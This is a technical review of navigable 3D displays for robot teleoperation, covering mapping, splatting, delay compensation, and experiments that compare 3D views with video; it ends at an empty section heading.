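A navigable 3D view is a computer model of the remote place, built from sensor data, in which the operator can move the viewpoint independently of the robot's cameras. It shows the map, the robot and the camera picture in one scene, so the operator doesn't have to combine information from separate windows. Researchers at Brigham Young University and Idaho National Laboratory developed such a view in the early 2000s for driving robots through buildings. Newer systems follow much the same steps but use more detailed sensor data.

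### From distances to a map

The robot first has to measure its surroundings. Ricks, Nielsen and Goodrich (2004), in *Ecological Displays for Robot Interaction*, used a robot with a laser range finder that took 180 distance readings, one for each degree of the half-circle in front. Sixteen sonars covered every side and were much less accurate, but only they could detect obstacles behind the robot. The display drew a green barrel at each laser reading and a blue one wherever a sonar detected an obstacle. It used only current readings, so a barrel disappeared once the sensors no longer detected the obstacle.

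To keep an obstacle on the screen, the software has to store it in a map, which requires knowing where the robot is. Suppose the robot is 4 metres east and 3 metres north of one corner of a building, facing north. The laser measures 2 metres to an obstacle 30 degrees to the left. The obstacle is then 4 − 2 sin 30° = 3 metres east and 3 + 2 cos 30° = 4.7 metres north of the corner. A 5-degree error in the robot's heading will misplace a wall 10 metres away by almost 90 centimetres.

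SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) software therefore compares each set of measurements with the existing map to correct its estimate of the robot's position, then adds them to the map. Small errors still build up, so after the robot has driven round a block of offices, the map may show the first corridor twice. The Idaho interface, described in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005), dealt with this using software from the research institute SRI International. When the robot returned to an area it had already explored, the software worked out how the new measurements fitted the old ones, which researchers call loop closure.

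The resulting map is usually an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small squares and stores how likely each one is to contain an obstacle. Squares that the robot has not measured are marked as unknown, so the operator can see what is left to explore. The walls of a room stay on the map after the robot leaves, so the operator does not have to remember them.

### Adding walls, a robot and live video

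The software lays this map on the floor of a virtual scene and raises the obstacles into walls, which help the operator judge depth and see where the robot can drive. The designers chose the height of the walls because the laser scanned only a single horizontal plane a few inches above the ground and could not measure how tall the obstacles were. A table may appear as four posts because the laser hits only its legs.

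Next, the software draws a model of the robot at its estimated position and heading, at the same scale as the map. The design draws on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the actions that surroundings make possible. For example, a gap 80 centimetres wide affords passage to a robot 65 centimetres wide. Because the robot and the map share a scale, the operator can see that the robot fits, with little room to spare. The picture would be useful even if Gibson was wrong that people perceive affordances directly, without inference.

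The live video appears on a flat panel in front of the robot model, in the direction the camera is pointing. If the camera turns 40 degrees to the left, the panel moves around the robot by the same angle. With this display, the team that drove with an off-centre camera at the 2002 rescue competition would have seen the picture off to one side.

The video and the map line up only approximately. For example, a camera that covers 60 degrees might have its video shown on a panel three metres in front of it and 3.5 metres wide. From the camera's position, every doorway in the video lines up with the same doorway on the map, but from above and behind the camera, only things at about the panel's distance line up.

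This mixture is called augmented virtuality because it adds real images to a virtual scene. Augmented reality, as in the glasses that Qu and colleagues tested, does the reverse.

The viewpoint normally follows the robot from above and behind, but in the Idaho version the operator could also look out from the robot's position or pull back to see the whole map. The operator could label places and lay translucent video stills over the matching parts of the map. In a similar display from Ricks and colleagues, the operator pressed a joystick button to leave a snapshot at the robot's location. An operator who forgot what was in a room could then look at its snapshot instead of sending the robot back.

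### Three design principles

Nielsen and colleagues explain the benefits of this display with three principles: a common frame of reference, a visible link between command and response, and an adjustable perspective.

A common frame of reference helps an operator who has all the facts but cannot fit them together. Nielsen and colleagues counted at least four frames of reference in their conventional display. The video showed the view from the camera, one indicator showed the camera's tilt from the robot's right side, another showed its sideways angle from above, and the map had north at the top. An operator could read all four correctly and still not know which doorway on the map appeared in the video. This is a failure of comprehension, but Nielsen and colleagues argue that a common frame also helps with perception and projection. With several robots, each robot's video and sensor readings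 can stay attached to its own model on a shared map.

A 3D view from behind the robot helps with projection because pushing the joystick forward always moves the robot into the scene, wherever the camera points. With video, the same command makes the image appear to slide sideways if the camera points left. On a north-up map, it moves the robot up the screen if the robot is facing north and down if it is facing south. A novice using video or a map may therefore not know what to expect.

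An adjustable perspective can prevent failures at all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. A close view may leave out an obstacle beside the robot, so the operator fails to perceive it. A view that suits steering may not show enough of the layout to plan a search, which makes comprehension harder. A sudden jump between views can disorient operators just when they need to anticipate the robot's next move, so Nielsen and colleagues recommend a smooth transition.

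Choosing a viewpoint takes attention, however, and can make the robot's movement on screen harder to match to the operator's commands. If the operator turns the viewpoint to face the robot, pushing forward moves the robot towards the viewer, and the robot's left is on the right of the screen.

Software can choose the viewpoint instead. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation*, built a system that does this for the operator of a simulated underwater vehicle. It compares possible viewpoints about 1.7 metres from the vehicle. It favours those with a clear line of sight to the vehicle and a view of things at many different distances, and penalises large jumps from the previous viewpoint. To keep the picture steady, the viewpoint moves only 30% of the remaining distance to the chosen position at each step. If that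 position stays the same, the viewpoint covers 83% of the distance in five steps (1 − 0.7⁵). Automatic viewpoint selection saves the operator some work, but the view can change when the operator doesn't want it to.

Nielsen and colleagues drew up their principles to explain why people had done better with the 3D display in their experiments. The experiments compared whole displays, so they cannot show how much each principle contributed. The researchers used reasoning to match the principles to levels of awareness and did not test awareness directly. The principles are still a sensible guide to design because each addresses a mistake that operators are known to make.

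### Hiding the delay

If commands and pictures together take a second to travel, an operator who waits to see a turn finish before straightening up will turn too far. Quickening hides this delay by moving the displayed robot as soon as the operator gives a command. In the version by Ricks and colleagues, it worked like this:

1. Ten times a second, the interface sent the robot a forward speed, a turning speed and the time, and kept a copy.
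2. Whenever the robot sent back measurements, it included the time of the last command it had received.
3. The interface deleted its copies of earlier commands, because they would no longer affect the robot's movement.
4. It calculated where the remaining commands should have taken the robot, and drew the robot there.

A robot that moves at speed v while turning at rate ω follows an arc with a radius of v/ω. In time t it turns through an angle of ωt, and its position changes by:

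forward = (v/ω) sin(ωt)

sideways = (v/ω)(1 − cos(ωt))

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s and turning at 30 degrees per second follows a circle with a radius of about 95 centimetres. After one second, the display would show the robot 48 centimetres farther forward and 13 centimetres to the side, turned by 30 degrees. The software also shifts the latest camera picture to match the direction from which the robot took it.

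A quickened display shows only the robot's predicted position, while other predictive displays also show its last known position. Ricks and colleagues justify leaving this out by quoting the view that "current error contains no information that is useful for correction". That is reasonable while the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the operator cannot see the gap between the predicted and last known positions.

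The prediction assumes that the robot carries out every command immediately and exactly, but real robots take time to speed up, and their wheels slip. Suppose a robot gets stuck against a kerb while the operator keeps commanding it forward at 0.5 m/s, with a delay of one second. Each new set of measurements puts the displayed robot back at the kerb, and the software then adds the last second of commanded movement, so the robot appears half a metre too far forward. If the operator lets go of the joystick, the error disappears within about a second. But if the radio link fails, no measurements arrive to correct the prediction. After ten seconds of forward commands, the displayed robot could be five metres from the real one, unless the software stops predicting.

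A robot that brakes on its own near obstacles is also harder to predict. Nielsen and colleagues used quickening in only one of their experiments, where the display had no stored map and errors were easy to correct. They left using it with a map for future work.

Some newer displays show the commanded position as well as the current one. *GHOST in the Robots* (Wei, Zaghloul and colleagues, 2026) describes GHOST, which lets one person in a headset control two four-legged robots with arms. A virtual gripper appears at once where the operator has told the real gripper to go, and a model of the real gripper then moves towards it. The preview does not include tools, so an operator sweeping with a dustpan cannot see where the dustpan will end up.

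Another possibility is to predict the missing video. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly available AI video models by giving them recent frames from a simulated car and having them generate the next eight, about half a second of video. No model kept its errors low and stable while running fast enough to keep up with the camera's 15 frames per second. Khalil and Kwon tested the models as released, so one trained or optimised for the task might do better.

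### Does a 3D view need less bandwidth than video?

Bruemmer and colleagues measured 3,000,000 bits per second for video alone and 64,000 for the whole interface with the 3D map in place of video, a ratio of about 47 to 1. A rough calculation shows how much such a ratio depends on the assumptions:

| What the robot sends | Assumptions | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laser readings and robot position | 180 distances of 16 bits and 3 position values of 32 bits, 10 times a second | 30,000 |
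| Video with each picture compressed separately | 640 × 480 pixels, 15 pictures a second, 1 bit per pixel | 4,600,000 |
| Video compressed across pictures | The same, at 0.1 bits per pixel | 460,000 |
| Uncompressed depth images | The same, at 16 bits per pixel | 74,000,000 |

These figures exclude the extra data that the network adds. The first kind of video needs about 155 times as much bandwidth as the laser. The second kind needs only about 15 times as much, because it uses the similarity between successive pictures. Bruemmer and colleagues used the first kind, so their ratio probably overstates the saving compared with modern video.

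The bandwidth saving can still determine whether a robot is usable. A link with a capacity of 100,000 bits per second could easily carry the laser readings but only two or three pictures a second of the more efficient video. The saving disappears if the operator keeps the live video in the 3D scene, as Nielsen and colleagues did. A designer could instead send occasional still pictures to show what the map leaves out.

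Modern 3D views often need more bandwidth than video because many robots send both colour and depth images. Compression reduces the amount of data, but GHOST could still update its 3D scene only 4.3 times a second, mainly because Wi-Fi bandwidth was limited.

### Colour point clouds and meshes

A depth camera measures the distance to the surface at each point in its picture. Software can turn these measurements into a point cloud using the same kind of calculation as for the laser, but with height added. It can also colour each point from the ordinary camera picture. Because the points include height, the view can show a table's top as well as its legs.

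Depth cameras leave gaps, for example on surfaces that reflect little light. GHOST fills them with a neural network that estimates the missing depths from the colour picture. This makes the scene more complete, but some of the surfaces on the screen are estimated, not measured. GHOST also has to combine the views from its two robots. The robots' own position estimates are not accurate enough to align the views, so every four seconds the software compares their laser measurements and corrects the alignment.

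On average, delivering the camera data takes 230 milliseconds, filling in the depths takes 131 and drawing the scene takes 14. The operator therefore sees the robots' surroundings as they were about 375 milliseconds earlier. The network causes most of this delay, and filling in the depths causes about a third.

Up close, a point cloud breaks into separate dots. A mesh joins the points into continuous surfaces made of triangles, so a wall hides what is behind it and software can calculate whether a robot arm would touch it. But the software that builds the mesh has to decide which points belong together, and it may leave a hole in a wall or join two objects that do not touch. *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026) describes a remote object-handling interface that needs extra processing to repair missing surfaces and other faults in its meshes. The interface combines the meshes with Gaussian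 splatting, which reproduces the objects' appearance.

### Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting draws a scene from many soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size and shape, a direction, an opacity and a colour that may change with the viewing angle. The computer projects the blobs onto the screen and blends them from front to back. If a blob that is 60% opaque sits in front of one that is 50% opaque, the first supplies 60% of the colour where they overlap, the second supplies half of the remaining 40%, and whatever is farther back supplies the last 20%.

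To build the scene, the software starts with a rough set of blobs and draws them as seen from a position where the camera took a picture. It compares the drawing with the picture, adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The result can look almost like a photograph, even from positions where the camera never was.

Splatting draws such scenes fast enough for an operator to look around in them. An earlier method, the neural radiance field, stores a scene in a neural network and takes much longer to draw it. The survey *From Fields to Splats* (2025) lists a teleoperation system that drew 0.98 frames per second with a neural radiance field and 151 with splatting.

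Building or updating a splat scene is much slower than drawing a finished one. In *Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Scene Reconstruction*, Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi (2026) ran three systems that combine splatting with SLAM, which processed only 0.4 to 1.1 frames per second. The runs were only 12 to 100 frames long, and the times include preparation and final processing, so longer runs might process more frames per second. In a separate test, a finished splat scene was drawn at 193 frames per second.

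Splats also take up a lot of memory. One scene that Dahal and colleagues measured had 319,222 blobs and took up 75.5 MiB, or about 248 bytes per blob, while a coloured point can fit into 15 bytes. Sending the whole scene at 3 million bits per second would take three and a half minutes. One compression method reduced the scene to 5.5 MiB, which would take about 15 seconds to send, with little change in picture quality. Another removed 90% of the blobs, but the smaller scene took slightly longer to draw than the original.

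In *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation*, Page, Susbielle and colleagues (2025) used splatting to help people fly a drone through an unknown site. The drone sends colour and depth images over Wi-Fi to a laptop on the ground, which builds the scene so that the heavy computation doesn't have to run on the drone. The operator uses one joystick to move the drone's goal and the other to move the viewpoint. The scene shows models of the drone at its current position and at its goal.

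Drawing the operator's view and improving the scene normally compete for the same computing time. Page and colleagues ran each task in its own process, with both using a single copy of the scene in the graphics processor's memory. The operator's view then ran at 30 frames per second without slowing down the mapping. After the drone turned 90 degrees, which took about four seconds, the new part of the scene was clear enough to use within five seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the splatting system they tested against. They counted the scene as clear enough when its typical error was no more than about 10% of the full brightness range.

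Page and colleagues tested this quality only from viewpoints the camera had already visited, so their result is weak evidence of how the scene looks from elsewhere. That matters a lot if the operator can move the viewpoint freely. Page and colleagues also assumed that nothing at the site moved.

Wei and colleagues considered splatting too slow for GHOST. This is compatible with the drone results because the two systems have different requirements. A five-second delay may be acceptable for a wall, which doesn't move, but not for a toy that one robot is handing to another. *ReMoSPLAT* (2025) describes a robot-arm system that pauses learning while the operator moves the arm and lets the operator trigger an update afterwards. If someone moves a box in the meantime, the scene still shows it in its old place. *A Shared-Autonomy Construction Robotic System for Overhead Works* (2025) describes one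 response to this problem: letting the blobs change position over time so they can follow moving objects.

### Looking around without waiting for the robot

A headset shows each eye a slightly different view of the scene and lets the operator look around by turning their head. With a camera that follows the head, as in the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, each head movement has to reach the robot before the picture can change. A navigable 3D view avoids this delay because it stores the scene near the operator. GHOST draws a new view 71 times a second, although the scene changes only 4.3 times a second. This lets the operator look around smoothly, but it may also make the scene seem more current than it is.

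Updates can also disturb the view. *GaussAnything* (2026) describes a headset that keeps its own copy of a splat scene and draws it from the wearer's latest head position. Adding new data immediately could overload the graphics processor and cause sudden visual faults, so the software adds it gradually. The picture stays stable, but parts of it may be out of date for longer.

*An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Priyadarshan, Pericu and colleagues, 2026) uses a headset to show a flat occupancy map and two camera panels instead of a detailed 3D scene, partly because photorealistic 3D needs so much computing power. The map sits below the front camera's picture, like the instruments in a car, to avoid clutter. The operator then has to match the map to the video, which is work the Brigham Young design was meant to reduce.

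## Do operators do better with 3D views than with video?

In most published tests, people drive a remote robot faster and hit fewer things with a navigable 3D view than with a conventional display. But both displays usually include live video, and the conventional one usually has a map too. The tests therefore show whether it helps to put everything into one scene instead of separate windows, but not whether a 3D view is better than video.

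A few experiments tested the question more directly by removing the video or the map. In those, the 3D view's advantage depended on the building and the task, and was sometimes too small to detect.

### Six experiments with one display

The largest set of results comes from tests of the 3D display developed at Brigham Young University and Idaho National Laboratory. Nielsen and colleagues report six experiments with it, with tasks ranging from following a set route to searching. Each experiment compared the 3D display with a conventional one that showed similar information in separate windows. *Comparing the Usefulness of Video and Map Information in Navigation Tasks* (Nielsen and Goodrich, 2006) gives fuller results for the maze and the obstacle course.

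In this table, the figure for the 3D display comes first and the figure for the conventional display second.

| Task | Robot | People | Average time | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route | Simulated | 32 | 212 s / 249 s | Collisions: 30 / 237 |
| Follow a set route | Real | 8 | 270 s / 553 s | Collisions: 6 / 83 |
| Map an unfamiliar room | Simulated | 30 per display | 178 s / 272 s, finishers only | Did not finish: 30% / 57%. Collisions: 5.1 / 14.9 |
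| Drive through a maze | Simulated | 24 | 208 s / 271 s | Collisions: 1.3 / 8.5 |
| Drive an obstacle course | Real | 18 | 205 s / 247 s | Times the robot protected itself: 24.8 / 36.3 |
| Drive through a maze with a delay of 0, 0.5 or 1 s | Simulated | 18 | 27%, 26% and 19% less with 3D | Collisions: 84%, 65% and 27% fewer with 3D |
| Look for flags down side corridors, fixed camera | Simulated | 44 per display | 181 s / 249 s | Collisions: 4.1 / 11.1 |
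| The same, movable camera | Simulated | 44 per display | 157 s / 250 s | Collisions: 0.6 / 6.0 |
| Search a cave for six minutes | Simulated | 18 | Fixed | Places identified: 21.1 / 18.1. Collisions: 4.8 / 8.6 |
| Search part of a building | Real | 18 | No significant difference | No significant difference in objects found |

The collision counts for the set route appear to be totals for everyone who took part. The others are averages.

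The biggest gain came on the set route with the real robot. Eight people drove it round a laboratory full of cardboard boxes from more than 700 metres away, and the 3D display halved their average time. They also rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX and steered less erratically. But there was a delay of about a second, and the 3D display used quickening to show the effect of each command immediately. Some of the gain may therefore come from hiding the delay, which designers could also try to do in other ways.

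In the mapping task, visitors to a science museum explored a simulated room with walls and obstacles. Nine of the 30 people with the 3D display failed to finish, compared with 17 of the 30 with the conventional one, often because they drove the robot into a wall and could not get it out. Nielsen and colleagues give no p-value. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, gives about 0.07, so the difference is suggestive but could be due to chance.

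The average times for this task include only the people who finished, 13 with the conventional display and 21 with the other. This probably makes the conventional display look faster than it was. If the weakest drivers were the ones who got stuck, more of them were excluded from the conventional group, and those who remained were better drivers on average than those in the other group. The true gain in speed may therefore be larger than the measured 34%.

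#### Does a 3D view make delay easier to cope with?

The maze with added delay did not use quickening, so the robot on the screen moved only after the delay. People with the 3D display and half a second of delay took about as long as people with the conventional display and no delay. Nielsen and colleagues suggest the 3D display made it easier to anticipate the robot's response, and they list robustness to delay among its benefits.

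Their figures support a weaker claim. With no delay, operators were 27% faster with the 3D display, and this advantage shrank to 19% with a delay of one second. Its advantage in collisions fell much more, from 84% to 27%. So delay slowed people down by a larger proportion with the 3D display than with the conventional one. They still did better with the 3D display at every delay tested, but this seems to be because it was easier to drive with in general.

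#### Driving and looking at the same time

In the flag-hunting task, a movable camera saved no time with a conventional display. People stopped at each junction, turned the camera to look down the side corridor, centred it again and drove on. They covered less distance than people with a fixed camera, who had to drive the robot into every dead end, but they drove more slowly.

With the 3D display, people generally kept moving while they looked around, and did not always centre the camera before carrying on. In this condition, the movable camera cut the average time from 181 seconds to 157. This fits the idea that the 3D scene kept people aware of which way the robot was facing while the camera pointed elsewhere. It is also some of the best evidence in the series for a benefit beyond easier steering, since the display made the movable camera more useful.

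#### Searching

In the last experiment, people searched a simulated cave shaped like a wheel, with cells at the ends of the spokes and on the floors above and below. They had to identify whether each cell had someone in it and what colour that person was wearing. In six minutes, they identified about 17% more cells with the 3D display than with the conventional one. Three of the 18 people identified every cell with the 3D display, which nobody did with the conventional one.

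The real search took place in a university building, where the researchers had hidden objects of various sizes among piles of Styrofoam and cardboard. People had to point the camera and zoom in to recognise them. Neither the total time nor the number of objects found differed significantly. The average time to identify an object fell from 44.5 seconds to 40.0, a small but statistically significant saving.

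The difference makes sense because a large part of the cave search was getting from one cell to the next, which the 3D display helps with. In the building, more of the work was making out a half-hidden object in the camera picture, which was the same in both displays. Nielsen and colleagues also noticed that many novices struggled to steer and work the camera with one joystick, and remark that the experiment sometimes seemed to be measuring thumb dexterity.

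### Is it the map, the video or the 3D view?

Only one experiment in the series separated the sources of information. Nielsen and Goodrich had people drive with video alone, with a map alone, or with both. The map was either flat or part of the 3D scene.

The simulated mazes had 42 turns and a single path to the exit. The real course was 50 metres long, had one right-angled turn, and narrowed to 1.2 metres. The real robot was 60 centimetres wide and protected itself from collisions, so Nielsen and Goodrich counted how often this protection activated.

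| What people saw | Maze: time | Maze: collisions | Real course: time | Real course: robot protected itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 366 s | 19.1 | 243 s | 38.8 |
| Flat map only | 258 s | 9.8 | 319 s | 46.9 |
| Flat map beside video | 271 s | 8.5 | 247 s | 36.3 |
| 3D map only | 196 s | 1.3 | 227 s | 28.6 |
| 3D map with video in it | 208 s | 1.3 | 205 s | 24.8 |

In the maze, people drove worst with video alone. Those who had only a 3D map finished in little more than half the time and hit the walls about once, compared with 19 times with video. Putting the video on a panel in an otherwise empty 3D scene made no real difference, and people who drove that way averaged 351 seconds and 22.7 collisions.

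In the real building, people finished 24% faster with video alone than with a flat map alone. They took slightly less time with a 3D map alone than with video, but the difference was not significant. The robot protected itself less often with the 3D map, so people may have been steering more safely at about the same speed. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the paper's table gives 28.6 against 38.8, while its text gives 18.7 against 36.6.

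Nielsen and Goodrich had expected the real course to give the same results as the maze. They think the results differed because the video from the real course was more informative. In the maze, a wall often filled the whole picture, and the path doubled back so much that nobody could see far ahead. Most obstacles on the real course were lower than the camera, so people could look over them and plan their next move.

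The quality of the map may also have mattered. In simulation, the mapping software received the robot's exact position, whereas the real robot had to estimate its position from its sensors. The maze therefore combined an unusually good map with unusually poor video, which makes it a poor model of most places other than a maze-like bunker where the robot has an excellent positioning system.

#### The same map, seen differently

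The flat map and the 3D map contained the same measurements, but the 3D map cut driving time by 24% in the maze and 29% on the real course. This is the clearest sign in the series that how a display presents information can matter as much as what information it includes.

It's less clear what made the difference. People complained that the flat map was too small and that it was hard to tell how the joystick would move the robot on it. The view from behind the robot avoids the second problem. A larger flat map that turned with the robot might have closed much of the gap without 3D graphics. Nielsen and colleagues leave the choice between north-up and forward-up maps to future work.

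#### Does video distract people from the map?

On the real course, adding a flat map to the video did not make people faster. They took 247 seconds with both and 243 with video alone, and said they spent most of their time looking at the video. When the video and map were part of one 3D scene, people did better than with the 3D map alone. Nielsen and Goodrich conclude that video and a map compete for attention when side by side but complement each other when combined.

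That is a reasonable explanation of the results on the real course. The claim that video can make people drive worse is less certain. In the maze, the average time was 258 seconds with the flat map alone and 271 with video added, but the difference was not significant. Among people who had already done the maze with the other of these two displays, the difference was larger, 238 seconds without video and 273 with it, but the p-value was still 0.09.

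### What happens when a 3D map replaces the video?

Bruemmer and colleagues tested whether people need video to drive a robot. They gave 64 visitors to the St. Louis Science Center, mostly high school students, three minutes each to drive a real robot around a maze of plywood, artificial rocks and artificial trees, and to map as much of it as possible. Everyone had a flat map. Half also had live video, and the other half had a 3D map in the same place on the screen.

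The researchers sent the video through the building's wired network, so that it was faster and sharper than a fully wireless link would have allowed. Poor reception therefore doesn't explain the results.

The two groups explored about the same share of the maze. People with the 3D map moved the joystick 14% less than people with video, which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload. They also made 23% fewer of what the researchers called navigational errors, averaging 11.0 compared with 14.3. Both groups felt about equally in control, rating their control on average 7.2 with the 3D map and 7.1 with video on a ten-point scale.

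The error count is a better measure of operators' awareness than a collision count. The robot would not drive into obstacles, and the joystick vibrated if an operator kept pushing in a blocked direction. Each vibration therefore meant that the operator either had not noticed the obstacle or had not understood why the robot had stopped.

An earlier experiment had suggested how video could cause this. As a robot approaches a doorway, the frame disappears from the picture before the robot reaches it. The operator sees the next room and thinks the robot is already through the door. When the robot stops to avoid hitting the frame, the operator can't see why from the video. A 3D map shows the robot still between the doorposts.

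The result does not show that a 3D map can replace video for other jobs. The task was to fill in a map, and everyone could see on the flat map which parts were missing. Nobody had to recognise anything, whereas finding a victim or reading a label would have required a camera.

In *Turn off the television!*, Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) argue more boldly for the 3D display. They describe a way of controlling robots "based not on video", and say that the 3D display reduced errors and bandwidth and increased people's feeling of control. Their fuller paper takes a more cautious view, which their evidence supports. In it, they write that operators can use video "in remarkable ways", and expect the best interface to balance video and the 3D display.

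The same paper also puts the effect of the display in proportion. In two other experiments, the researchers changed how much of the driving the robot did:

- In the first, 107 visitors had one minute to find five objects. They found 2.9 on average when the robot drove itself and accepted occasional corrections, and 2.4 when they steered.
- In the other, 20 teams of six people looked for three mannequins. They took 467 seconds on average when the robot did most of the driving and 641 when they steered.

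The second gain, a 27% saving in time, is about as large as many of the gains from 3D displays. An organisation with a limited budget might benefit as much from improving the robot's driving as from improving the operator's display, at least where the robot can navigate on its own.

### Do operators know more, or only drive better?

In all six experiments in the Brigham Young series, Nielsen and colleagues inferred awareness from how people drove the robot rather than testing it directly. In the mapping task, for example, people with the 3D display kept the robot an average of 85 centimetres from the nearest obstacle, compared with 74 centimetres with the conventional display. The researchers call this "a strong indication" of awareness.

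It indicates awareness of the robot's surroundings, but not of its location or the overall mission. Participants also said they could anticipate the robot's response better with the 3D display, but this is a self-rating, with the usual weaknesses.

#### Maps of a home

In *Teleoperation of Domestic Service Robots*, Mast, Španěl and colleagues looked at both what operators understood and how they performed. They gave 27 people four tasks with a remotely operated household robot. They compared two ways of adding a 3D map of the whole environment with a control condition.

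The 3D maps helped substantially in three of the four tasks. People found objects sooner and had fewer collisions. In most situations they also had lower workload, better situation awareness and a more accurate mental model of the home. The more accurate mental model is especially useful evidence because it is hard to explain by easier steering alone.

If a 3D map of the whole environment does not help with every household task, a designer cannot assume it will help with a new one.

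#### Drone video set in a landscape

A drone has little to bump into, but its operator can't easily tell which piece of ground the camera is showing. In *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, Drury, Richer and colleagues tested whether showing the surrounding terrain helps.

Twelve employees of a technology company watched two recordings of a simulated drone flight, each about 13 minutes long. They looked for lost hunters in orange jackets and marked each one on a paper map. One recording showed only the video. The other showed the same video, at the same size, on top of a 3D landscape drawn from stored terrain data, with an outline of the drone in front of it.

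Nobody flew the drone, so better steering can't explain any difference in the results. The task was also close to a direct test of awareness, since people had to work out where something was on the ground.

With the landscape, the marks were 54 millimetres from the right place on average, compared with 66 millimetres for plain video. The map was 250 millimetres wide, so the average error with the landscape was still about a fifth of its width. People also rated their sense of where the drone was in relation to the hunters at 3.9 out of 7 with the landscape and 2.7 without it. They missed about three hunters with either display, with no significant difference between the two.

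The gain in accuracy depends heavily on one participant. Drury and colleagues counted every missed hunter as an error of 125 millimetres, half the width of the map, to avoid rewarding people who marked only the hunters they were sure about. One person marked no hunters with plain video and so scored the full 125. Without that person, the average gain falls from about 13 millimetres to 10 and is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09).

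The direction of the result still fits the idea that seeing the surroundings helps people locate what they see. Several participants said the wider view helped them get their bearings. The landscape did not help them notice more hunters, which is unsurprising because it added nothing to the part of the picture that showed the hunters.

### Do headsets and live 3D scenes add anything?

In the older ground-robot studies, operators saw a simple map on an ordinary screen. In newer systems, they often wear a headset and see detailed point clouds. The headset usually comes with new controls, so it is harder to tell whether an improvement is due to the display or the controls.

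#### A search in an abandoned warehouse

Walker, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024), in *The Cyber-Physical Control Room*, tested such a system in a cluttered, disused warehouse. Twenty-four people each drove a four-legged robot through an area of about 280 square metres, looking for six objects such as a fire extinguisher and a box of fuses. After finding each object, they had to find a human teammate who had since moved.

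Half of the participants wore a headset that showed live stereo video on a panel and a live 3D point cloud they could walk around, enlarge or shrink. The other half used an ordinary screen, with flat video in one window and the same point cloud in another. They drove with a keyboard and turned the point cloud with a mouse.

The headset group took 30.4 minutes on average to finish, 28% less than the screen group's 42.4 minutes. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.046), partly because times in the screen group varied so much. The two groups rated their displays about equally usable.

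The trial suggests that people made better use of video and a point cloud together when they wore a headset. Stereo vision, hand-held controllers and the ability to change the view by moving one's head could each have contributed. Both groups had video and the same point cloud, so the trial did not test whether a point cloud is better than video.

Walker and colleagues designed the search for the teammate as a test of awareness. The teammate moved to places that the robot's forward camera would miss but the point cloud would show, so an operator who watched both could follow the teammate. The researchers conclude that the headset helped operators keep track of their teammate, based on how long operators took to find the teammate. They did not ask operators where they thought the teammate was.

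People with the headset also tilted the robot to look their teammate in the face in 71 of 84 conversations, compared with 26 of 84 for the screen group. This may show that they felt more present or that their controls made tilting easier, but it doesn't show that they knew more about the warehouse.

#### GHOST with and without its 3D scene

Wei and colleagues compared GHOST, which lets one person in a headset control two robots with arms, with the robot maker's tablet interface. The two differ in both display and controls. The tablet shows the view from the robot's cameras, and an operator with two robots needs two tablets. With GHOST, the robot's gripper follows the operator's hand, whereas the tablet's joysticks set how fast the gripper moves.

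Fifteen novices tried two tasks with each interface. They were 1.6 times as likely to succeed with GHOST when handing a soft toy from one robot to the other, and four times as likely when lifting a large box with both robots. Their usability ratings did not differ significantly between the interfaces, and some complained about the quality of the 3D scene or discomfort from motion.

These results show that the whole system worked better than two tablets, but not why. A second test gives a better idea of the reason. Three experienced operators tried nine tasks with GHOST, with the tablets, and with a version of GHOST that showed ordinary camera pictures instead of the 3D scene, making 27 combinations of person and task for each interface. Wei and colleagues counted a combination as feasible unless the person failed more than three of five attempts.

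| Interface | Feasible combinations, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| GHOST with its 3D scene | 26 |
| GHOST with camera pictures only | 22 |
| Tablets | 20 |

Most of the speed improvement seems to have come from the hand controls, because removing the 3D scene changed the times only slightly. The scene mainly helped operators finish difficult jobs. All three operators could reliably sweep cubes into a dustpan with the 3D scene, but only one could with camera images alone. Without the scene, operators were also less reliable at lifting the box and getting a robot through a heavy door.

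When the software reconstructed the 3D scene badly, as happened with cluttered or flexible objects, people sometimes worked at least as fast with camera pictures alone. Wei and colleagues conclude that an inaccurate 3D scene can be worse than none.

All three experienced operators co-wrote the paper. They had built the system, had practised with it more than anyone else and knew what they hoped to find. A difference of four combinations out of 27 among three such people is too little evidence to establish how much a 3D scene helps. The comparison is still worth repeating with independent operators, because it changed the display and kept the controls the same.

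#### A flat map in a headset

A headset does not have to contain a 3D scene. In the extended-reality study by Priyadarshan and colleagues, 20 people drove a wheeled robot along a short indoor course with obstacles. They wore a headset throughout and used three displays:

| Display | Average time | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rear cameras | 56.0 s | 0.75 |
| Cameras and a flat map | 44.7 s | 0.20 |
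| Cameras, a flat map and vibration near obstacles | 41.9 s | 0.30 |

The paper's text gives slightly different times (55.6, 46.1 and 42.8 seconds), but the order is the same. The map seems to have reduced both time and collisions. When the hand-held controllers also vibrated, operators drove slightly faster and had slightly more collisions.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The study reports no significance tests. An average of 0.75 collisions among 20 people is only 15 in total, and one person had six. The obstacles stayed in the same places, and the paper does not say whether the researchers varied the order of the displays. If people used the cameras alone first, they may have improved partly because they had learned the course.

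The researchers also say that vibration significantly reduced cognitive load. In their questionnaire, they asked whether people found the vibrations helpful, clear or distracting, which is not a measure of workload.

This study compares video with video plus other information. It does not test a navigable 3D view, though its title and headset might suggest that it does. Its results are more useful as a reminder that a flat map can help people who have only video. A flat map beside the video made no difference in the Brigham Young building, possibly because people could already see most of the course. In this study, people with cameras alone often hit things that were in the cameras' blind spots, and a map can show those things.

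### Which tasks show a gain?

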